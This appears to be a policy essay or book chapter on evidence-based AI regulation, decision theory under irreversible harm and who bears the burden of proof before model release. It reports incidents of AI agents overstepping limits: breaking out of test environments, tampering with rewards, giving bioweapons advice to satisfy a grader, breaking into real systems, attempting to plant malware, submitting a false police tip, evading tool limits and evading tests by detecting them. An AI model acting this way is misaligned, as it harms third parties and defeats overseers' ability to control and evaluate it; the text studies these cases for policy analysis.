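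### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and asked a group of experts co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which the group produced, recommended basing policy on evidence but defined evidence broadly, to include simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as observed harm. The experts noted that nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive damage. They were uncertain whether warnings of the most extreme risks are right, but thought that if they are, the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious.

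Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, several of whom also worked on the California report, made a similar case in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want policy both to draw on scientific understanding and to speed up the production of evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

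*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, values evidence but argues that requiring a high standard of it before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are easy to measure or have happened before produce more evidence than harms that are diffuse or unprecedented, regardless of their size. Companies also hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. If regulation has to wait for evidence, a company can delay it by not looking for problems or not publishing them. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985, which called for more research to put off regulation.

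The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Many of the 15 goals that Casper and his co-authors propose for "evidence-seeking" regulation, such as incident reporting and access for outside researchers, overlap with the measures in *Science*. The camps still disagree about how far governments should go before that evidence arrives. Disclosure rules can make companies publish what they know, but they do not stop anyone from training a dangerous model in the meantime. The Californian experts' broad definition of evidence reduces this disagreement but does not end it, because a forecast counts as evidence only for people who trust the method behind it.

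### Scenarios, experiments and incidents

According to an old theoretical argument for loss of control, a system that learns to achieve a goal by any available means may treat human restrictions as obstacles. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in artificial scenarios. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found frontier models taking harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, though it has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a scenario in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau also asked what such constructed scenarios can prove. They can prove that a model is capable of a behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere.

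An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence about causes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 tasks with known loopholes, so that it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tried to tamper with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models behaved as badly. Heavy exposure to cheating can therefore produce much wider misconduct. Anthropic had also found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments in its actual training mix, so the cause was present outside the experiment, though in a weaker form.

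In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. In all four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic was most concerned by a case in which its Claude Mythos 5 model tried very hard to plant malware on PyPI, the site from which programmers install most Python software.

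The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards that Anthropic attaches to its generally released models were off, as is usual in such tests.

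Anthropic blames its own security and two faults in the models. The models seem to have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. This complicates the objection that artificial scenarios provide little evidence. Claude attacked real systems at least partly because it mistook the real world for a test, so behavior that a model shows only when it thinks it is being tested can still do damage outside tests.

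### Claude on real websites

On October 9, 2026 Anthropic published a further set of cases, which did not all come from hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data for which users needed an access token or had to pay a fee.
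- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and the fee to a state agency. Some of the other websites also belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents, but still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

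The case that drew the most attention began on July 18. Someone at Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after the tip.

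Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is one step in the theoretical account of loss of control, and the October cases are good evidence that it occurs in everyday web tasks and in a model far from the most capable. They also show that a developer can take months to notice what its own models have done.

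None of the four categories involves the later links, in which a model pursues its own aims after the task is over, resists shutdown or tries to keep itself running beyond its developer's reach. In an earlier risk assessment of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, although it had seen that the model was willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks. The October report also gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, as Rijo points out, so nobody can calculate a rate from it, let alone project one onto stronger models.

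### The sceptics' reading of the same facts

Many security professionals regard all this as ordinary negligence. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI case more of a containment story than an attacker story, and thought that 30-year-old cybersecurity fundamentals still decide the outcome. On this view, companies gave powerful software an open connection and did not monitor it closely enough, and the remedy is to close the connection and improve the monitoring.

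The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make the most careful version of the argument in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agree that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and their misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. If dangerous behaviour always appears early and is poorly hidden, society will be warned in time. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore deal with specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, instead of treating every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe.

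Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They don't consider control a solved problem, and they want more research on it, legal liability for AI companies, and standards for how those companies govern themselves.

Negligence in configuring the network explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it attacked what it found there. Predicting what will happen after the next misconfiguration therefore requires knowing about the model as well as the network.

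The continuity argument is harder to assess, because people know only about the incidents they have found. If some skilful agents had escaped notice, the record would still consist mostly of clumsy ones. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the January incident. Its second search covered roughly 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is moderately reassuring about the models of 2026, but it is weak evidence that later models will be equally easy to catch.

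Warnings about AI can also go further than the evidence supports. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) criticises commentators who conflate different kinds of reports about AI and cyberattacks to raise fear. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts should make it clear that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents make those risks more credible, but far from clear. The letter's claim that outsiders have too little insight into what unreleased models can do is better supported.

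### Applying the rules to this record

Whether the evidence is enough to require action depends on the harm. For unauthorised actions by AI agents, including break-ins, the evidence now meets even a rule that requires proof, because these actions have happened repeatedly and researchers understand some of their causes. In the terms of the Rio and Commission debates, they have become a matter of prevention. Permanent loss of control is still a matter of precaution, and the candidate rules lead to different conclusions about whether to act on it.

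If the mere possibility of harm were enough to require action, governments would have to act against permanent loss of control, but also against any measure that might conceivably make it worse. Requiring proof of harm would prevent them from acting until they had it, and by then it would probably be too late.

The risk meets Resnik's test of plausibility. Training can produce models that treat restrictions as obstacles, and a much more capable model with the same habit could be hard to correct. Some of the remaining steps are conjecture, such as a model continuing to operate for long against determined opposition, but Resnik does not require every step to be demonstrated.

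A minimum probability of harm is not a usable test for when to act. The failure rate was nine in 43 in the British tests, about one in 47,000 in Anthropic's first search and one in 120 million in its second, which included vast numbers of runs without internet access. None of these figures is the probability of a permanent loss of control, and that probability can't be calculated from them. Officials who insist on a number will have to rely on expert guesses.

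The early links in the chain meet the standard of partial observation but the later ones do not, so the decision to act depends on how much of the chain a government wants to see first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its scale of loss-of-control risk. A government could reasonably act at that point, because if it waited until a model successfully resisted correction, that resistance might itself be the harm it wanted to prevent.

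Expert disagreement is the easiest test to meet, because there are informed people on both sides. CBS News reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a public letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time". Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the pair's earlier proposal to give "speculative" risks a lower priority.

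Under Randall's sliding scale, the possible remedies need different levels of justification. Compulsory incident reports, independent audits and tighter containment would produce evidence as well as protection, and the unauthorised actions alone justify them. Kapoor and Narayanan support stronger controls without accepting the catastrophic forecasts. A long halt to frontier training is a much stronger remedy, and the case for it has to rest on the risk of permanent loss of control. A government could order a halt on the present evidence if it accepts a plausible mechanism or serious expert disagreement as sufficient, but not if it requires an agreed probability or direct observation of the later steps towards loss of control.

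## Acting now or waiting to learn: the decision theory of irreversible harm

Both sides of the AI debate advise waiting until more is known. Opponents of regulation want governments to wait before restricting a technology whose dangers nobody has proved, while supporters of precaution want companies to wait before building or releasing it. The advice is useless without some account of what people lose by each kind of waiting and what they can learn in the meantime.

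In the 1970s, economists worked out how to decide between acting now and waiting to learn when harm may be irreversible. They had wilderness and forests in mind, but a few have recently applied the theory to AI, with very different results. In one model, the best course is to spread AI through the economy over about half a century. In another, people now alive would live longer on average with superintelligence, even if it had a 90 per cent chance of killing them all.

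### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about natural areas whose future value is uncertain. If people keep a forest now, they can still clear it later, but they cannot restore it once they have cleared it. Keeping it therefore preserves a choice, which is valuable if they will know more when they make it. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year.

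The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that could be cleared for farmland of known value, but whose plants may contain useful genetic information. Conventional cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever. It leaves out the option of keeping the forest for now, finding out what its plants contain and then deciding. Clearing the forest now is justified only if it is worth more than this option too, which is a harder test to pass.

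The same reasoning applies to an AI system that has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Deploying it now yields an immediate gain of 10, followed by a further gain of 100 if it is safe or a loss of 500 if it is dangerous. Nobody can withdraw the system once it is deployed. A company that waits one period gives up the immediate 10 but can still choose whether to deploy.

| Option | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Average |
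|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 110 | −490 | 50 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting to learn the truth yields 90, because it gives up only the immediate 10 and avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 500 = 50. A conventional analysis leaves out this option, so it would compare 50 with 0 and recommend deployment. The calculation assumes no risk aversion, since a gain of 100 exactly offsets a loss of 100. With these payoffs, waiting to learn is better whenever the probability of danger is above 2 per cent.

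Economists use "option value" for more than one of these differences. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two of them. The quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait, which here is 90 − 40 = 50. The option value of investment theory is the net advantage of waiting, which here is 90 − 50 = 40. The OECD, however, calls this net advantage "quasi-option value".

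Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test passes every safe system but misses a share *m* of dangerous ones. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of 50 × (1 − *m*), which exceeds the 10 lost by waiting if *m* is below 80 per cent. Even a test that catches one dangerous system in four therefore justifies the delay. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. Waiting for a test that catches every dangerous system but rejects 45 per cent of safe ones yields 49.5, slightly less than deploying now.

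If people can discover the danger only by using the system, they learn nothing by waiting, which yields 40 and is worse than deploying immediately. A small trial may help, depending on the kind of harm. Suppose the company deploys to 5 per cent of users and the trial reveals whether the system is dangerous. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, as with bad medical advice, the average result is 0.5 + 90 − 2.5 = 88, nearly as good as a perfect test. If a single dangerous copy can do all the damage, as with permanent loss of control, the average falls to 40.5, so a trial is a poor way to learn about that kind of harm.

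Option value may also matter less in practice than the attention it receives suggests. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but had a considerably smaller effect than conventional questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. For AI, the comparable question is how large the loss would be, and whether 500 is the right figure rather than 5 or 5 million.

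### When the prospect of learning favours boldness

The result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry holds for all-or-nothing choices and for choices whose benefits rise in proportion to the amount invested. Many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how much computing power to use or how many customers to serve. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that, for decisions of this kind, the prospect of learning can justify a larger commitment today.

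One of his examples is a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) examines this example at length. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. If they cannot, the firm buys more, because it needs the machines in place to profit if the price is high. By the same logic, a government that expects to find out whether an AI system is safe might build data centres now so that it can use the system as soon as it is found to be safe.

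Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found a further limit in 2000, which depends on people's attitudes to risk. *Risk aversion* is how strongly someone dislikes a gamble, and *prudence* is how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them hold back today. The three concluded that, for small risks, the prospect of learning increases caution today if prudence is more than twice risk aversion, and otherwise reduces it. In the utility function economists use most, with risk-aversion coefficient γ, this condition is γ + 1 > 2γ, so the prospect of learning increases caution only if γ is below 1. Many economists think 2 or more is realistic. Intuitively, the prospect of learning can reduce caution because people who expect better information also expect to cope better later, so they have less reason to hold back now.

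Narain and colleagues, including Anthony Fisher of the 1974 result, reply that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning can favour caution even where the condition fails. They consider the true exceptions somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. Whoever is right, the original theorem covers a simple choice between deploying an AI system and holding it back. It does not cover choices about scale, where whether learning favours caution depends on the details.

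### Ruin and repeated risk

The worked example concerns a single system, but developers keep producing new ones. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that repetition makes small risks of ruin unacceptable. Ruin here means a loss that rules out recovery, as when a gambler has no money left to bet.

If each exposure has an independent probability *p* of causing ruin, the probability of ruin within *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1 per cent risk for each generation of AI models, the total risk is about 18 per cent over 20 generations and 63 per cent over 100. People who accept each gamble separately can therefore take on a total risk they would never have accepted at the start. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* compares this with jumping off a two-storey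 building, which someone may survive once but not if they keep doing it.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that an activity with a suspected risk of ruin should not go ahead without near-certainty that it is safe. They limit this rule to irreversible, systemic harm, meaning harm that can spread through a connected world. In their view, the rule covers genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross with wild relatives, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for a few nuclear power stations, because an accident would remain local. They do not discuss AI, but software that can copy itself across the internet seems to fit their description better than the crops do, provided that it can cause ruin.

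The arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same from one generation to the next. If developers halved it with each generation, starting from 1 per cent, the total would never exceed about 2 per cent. The argument is therefore strong against a developer that takes the same risk each time, but much weaker against one whose safeguards improve faster than its models become dangerous. To keep the total below 1 per cent over 20 equally risky generations, a developer would have to hold the risk in each to about 0.05 per cent or less.

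Past survival gives little reassurance. Taleb and colleagues compare people who rely on it to someone who calls Russian roulette safe because the last round killed nobody. If the risk of disaster were 1 per cent per generation, there would still be an 82 per cent chance of 20 generations without one, so surviving that long is only weak evidence that the risk is zero rather than 1 per cent.

The paper's second argument is less convincing. It assumes that the harm is infinite because ruin lasts for ever. Any non-zero probability multiplied by an infinite harm is also infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. But humanity would probably have died out eventually anyway, in which case the loss is vast but finite. The argument also fails if both options carry some risk of ruin, as in the pandemic counterexample to Peterson's rule. Both would then have infinite expected harm, and the only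 way to choose would be to compare probabilities.

Taleb and colleagues could answer that doing without a new technology carries practically no risk of ruin, since life has survived natural variation for 3 billion years. That record is weak evidence of safety in a world with nuclear weapons and laboratory-made viruses. Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing a threat to adding an intervention against it, because interventions have unforeseen effects. On that reasoning, building a superintelligence to protect people from other dangers would be a particularly bad idea.

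There is still a good argument for a very low limit on the risk from each new generation, as long as abstaining carries a clearly smaller risk of ruin than going ahead.

### Choosing by the worst case

Some philosophers would make decisions without probabilities. The *maximin* rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this rule cannot be right in general. If one option could yield 7 or 6 and another could yield 15 or 5, maximin chooses the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

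Maximin also produces strange results in the worked example. Never deploying and waiting for a perfect test both have a worst outcome of 0, so they tie under maximin, even though never deploying averages 0 and waiting averages 90. If the test misses one dangerous system in a million, the worst outcome of waiting becomes −500, and never deploying ranks first.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions:

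- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
- The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Permanent loss of control over AI meets the first and third conditions fairly clearly. It also meets the fourth, at least by Resnik's standard of plausibility.

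The second condition is the hardest to satisfy. A healthy person with a comfortable income may care little about faster economic growth, but someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about faster medical research. The condition also assumes that abstaining guarantees an acceptable minimum, which it cannot do for a single company whose competitors carry on. The same problem arose with Hansson's test of alternative causes.

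*Minimax regret* gives more weight to lost benefits. It measures how far each outcome falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If nobody can learn anything in the worked example, deploying a dangerous system has a regret of 490 and never deploying a safe one has a regret of 110, so never deploying is the best option under this rule. Deploying now has the highest expected value. If a perfect test is available, waiting for it is best under both rules, so the choice of rule matters most when there is nothing to learn.

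In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik prefers expected value because assuming the worst ignores how strong the evidence is. He imagines two new pesticides, each with one preliminary study. The first looks very likely to cause cancer and the second shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise has to restrict both equally. Tomasik would rather assign them probabilities of causing cancer, say 0.9 and 0.4. He admits that such numbers are inexact and somewhat arbitrary, but thinks assuming one particular result is even more arbitrary.

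Tomasik criticises the popular version of the precautionary principle, and Gardiner's conditions already exclude many of the cases that bother him. He also favours caution about transformative technologies. His example is molecular nanotechnology. If it works, people could use it for billions of years, so there is no hurry to develop it, whereas a failure could increase suffering indefinitely. The main limit he sees is that careful developers cannot fall too far behind careless ones, which he would address through something like arms control instead of a race.

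### Slow adoption or learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the reasoning about one forest to an entire economy. In its model, every industry begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage is proportional to its power, and some of the industries that adopted it cannot switch back. Society does not know whether a disaster will happen, but it becomes more confident that none will with each year that passes without one.

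In their main example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 8 per cent, and 40 years reduce it to about 3 per cent. Each industry using the new technology has an even chance of being unable to abandon it after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times the industry's output. The best policy is to begin slowly, in the industries where misuse would do least harm, and speed up later. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows at 2.6 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years, and if it grows at 3.8 per cent, almost 60.

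Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption, because it makes misuse more damaging and makes the distant benefits so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces their total value. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead. Companies left to themselves adopt too early in either growth scenario, because they bear only part of the damage.

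The figure of 40 to 60 years is an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. Their economic model also covers only the use of AI across industries. Keeping a frontier AI system out of banks and schools for decades would not stop it from escaping control inside the laboratory that trained it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that people learn about a technology's harms over time whether or not anyone uses it. He calls that kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes any harm more likely to be discovered.

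His model has two periods. Suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 5, and that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20 per cent. If full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful and people can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of about 32 per cent. Between those two thresholds, society accepts an expected loss in the first period in exchange for information it can use in the second.

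If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing can lead a planner to adopt either more or less AI. A planner who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere holds back to avoid a permanent mistake, while one who would otherwise have refused may adopt it on a small scale to learn more. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* also finds that the case for speed is much weaker if "the cat is out of the bag" once AI is adopted.

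Whether society can realistically learn about a harm through testing or only through use depends on the harm. The effects of AI on jobs, education and public debate depend on how millions of people respond, which no laboratory can reproduce. Gans is mostly concerned with harms of this sort, and his argument is persuasive for them. Tests can at least partly reveal whether a model knows how to make a dangerous virus or resists being switched off, so society has less need to learn about those dangers through use. But testing is not always separate from the real world. In the British government's test of Mythos 5, a controlled exercise affected real organisations.

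Learning is also useless if it cannot change what people do. Gans therefore recommends supporting research on several AI architectures, so that a regulator who discovers a serious fault in the dominant one has an alternative.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Neither of these models was designed for extinction, which is the main subject of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year that people use it, but each year also carries a constant risk that it kills everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

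δ × *v* ≤ *g*,

where δ is the annual risk of extinction, *g* is the extra growth, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, society should use AI until *v* reaches 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, the limit is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should stop at once.

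At a risk of 1 per cent, the answer depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which the coefficient γ from the earlier discussion also measures. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of life then rises so slowly that *v* reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction is 33 per cent. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and *v* reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 per cent. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

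Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people adopt AI once and either die immediately or enjoy the benefits. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
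|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable have little left to gain from it. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, and so more reason to gamble. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, since extra years do not lose their value as extra consumption does.

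Jones describes his annual risks of 1 and 2 per cent as completely made up, and he wants to show how the answer varies rather than estimate it. His method also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would consider the first much worse, because it could end human history, and would accept less risk than the table allows.

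The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to the model. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which a pause is the best policy.

### Why delay can be irreversible too

The OECD notes that in climate policy, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions, and they cannot easily undo the warming that occurs while they wait. Delaying AI has a similar problem if AI would have saved lives, because people who die during the delay cannot benefit from a later decision.

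Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his case on the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, or some 62 million a year. He thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. His analysis is "person-affecting", which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

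The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If they survive its launch, they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent.

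That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of 33 per cent. The calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. If the value of a life grew in proportion to the square root of its length, the limit would be 83 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and later versions of his calculation include a mild aversion to such gambles.

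The more realistic question is when to launch. In his model, one in 40 of the people now alive dies each year, so another year of safety research has to reduce the risk enough to make up for those deaths. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a year of research must, on his assumptions, reduce it by about two percentage points. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when research progresses fairly slowly, because with rapid progress the launch is soon safe, while very slow progress makes waiting pointless. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

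In a more detailed version, Bostrom recommends moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and then pausing before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest when researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. When he adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it fails, as in the worked example.

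This plan would be hard to carry out. The people in charge would have to hold a finished AGI securely for months while competitors caught up, and still have enough lead time to respond to a bad test result. If research on earlier, weaker systems proved just as productive, there would also be less reason to hurry to AGI.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an example. Häggström is 58, though, and on Bostrom's reasoning older people have more to gain from an early launch. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter objected that totals of life-years leave out much of what ordinary people value. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. In his preface to the forum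 version, he also warns that the paper leaves out other important factors.

The largest omission is future generations. If they count, the main drawback of a year's delay is the chance that something else destroys civilisation during that year. Suppose this chance is 0.1 per cent and the risk of catastrophe from AI is 20 per cent, as before. Another year of research would then be worthwhile if it reduced the AI risk by only 0.08 percentage points, about a twenty-fifth of what the person-affecting calculation requires. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be justified on this view if they make extinction less likely.

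A delay is therefore irreversible for those who die during it, but unlike extinction it usually leaves humanity able to launch later. Someone who cares only about people now alive could still reasonably favour a delay, but only if it improved safety quickly. In the worked example, waiting for a perfect test beats immediate deployment by 40, so waiting would be the worse choice if deaths during the delay reduced its value by more than 40 on the same scale. If the test misses half of all dangerous systems, waiting is better by only 15.

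## Who must prove what before a model is built or released

Tests of frontier models rarely settle whether a model is dangerous, so lawmakers have to decide who bears the burden of proof, and therefore who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Supporters of precaution usually put this burden on the developer, as the 1998 Wingspread Statement put it on the proponent of an activity. The burden can be very heavy or very light, depending on what the developer must prove and how strong the evidence must be.

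### Four settings

A rule about proof has four settings, and lawmakers can adjust each one separately:

- Someone carries the burden, usually the developer or the government.
- That side has to establish a particular claim, such as that the model is safe, that its benefits outweigh its risks, or that a catastrophe is imminent.
- The evidence has to reach a certain strength, known as the standard of proof. British and American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.
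- Something happens if the evidence falls short. The authority may ban the model, delay it, restrict it to certain users or let it go ahead.

American law has long treated new food additives and old industrial chemicals in opposite ways. Since 1958, the maker of a new additive has had to show a reasonable certainty of no harm before selling it. For chemicals already on the market, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned almost all asbestos products. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate measure. Nobody in the case seriously doubted that asbestos causes cancer, but the agency lost because it had to prove much more than danger.

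### The same test under two rules

Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that an evaluator has a test which flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. These are the average results for 1,000 models:

| Test result | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

A flagged model is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous, because safe models are much more common. If the government must show that a flagged model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it fails, and the developer can release the model. If the developer must instead show that the risk is below 1 per cent, it cannot release even a model that passed the test.

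Neither rule uses the test. If the government bears the burden of proof, all 1,000 models are released, including the 100 dangerous ones. If the developer bears it, none are released, although 900 are safe. The test result affects the decision only if the limit is between 2.4 and 47 per cent. By the formula for weighing false alarms against missed dangers, C/(C + L), a limit in that range is right if a missed danger does between about 1.1 and 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. For a catastrophe, the ratio could be far higher. The strict limit would then be correct, and the test would not be good enough to justify releasing even the models that pass it.

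A second test of the same accuracy helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of those in the first. A model that passes both tests has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and one that fails both has an 88 per cent chance. With two tests, developers can meet their burden of proof for some models, and the government can meet its burden for others. A model that passes one test and fails the other has a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the two rules still lead to opposite results for it.

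But mistakes in testing often have a common cause. Suppose that the 20 dangerous models passed the first test because they detected that it was a test. They would probably detect the second one too. The second test would then remove only safe models from the group that passed, and the risk for a model with two passes would be 2.7 per cent, slightly higher than after one.

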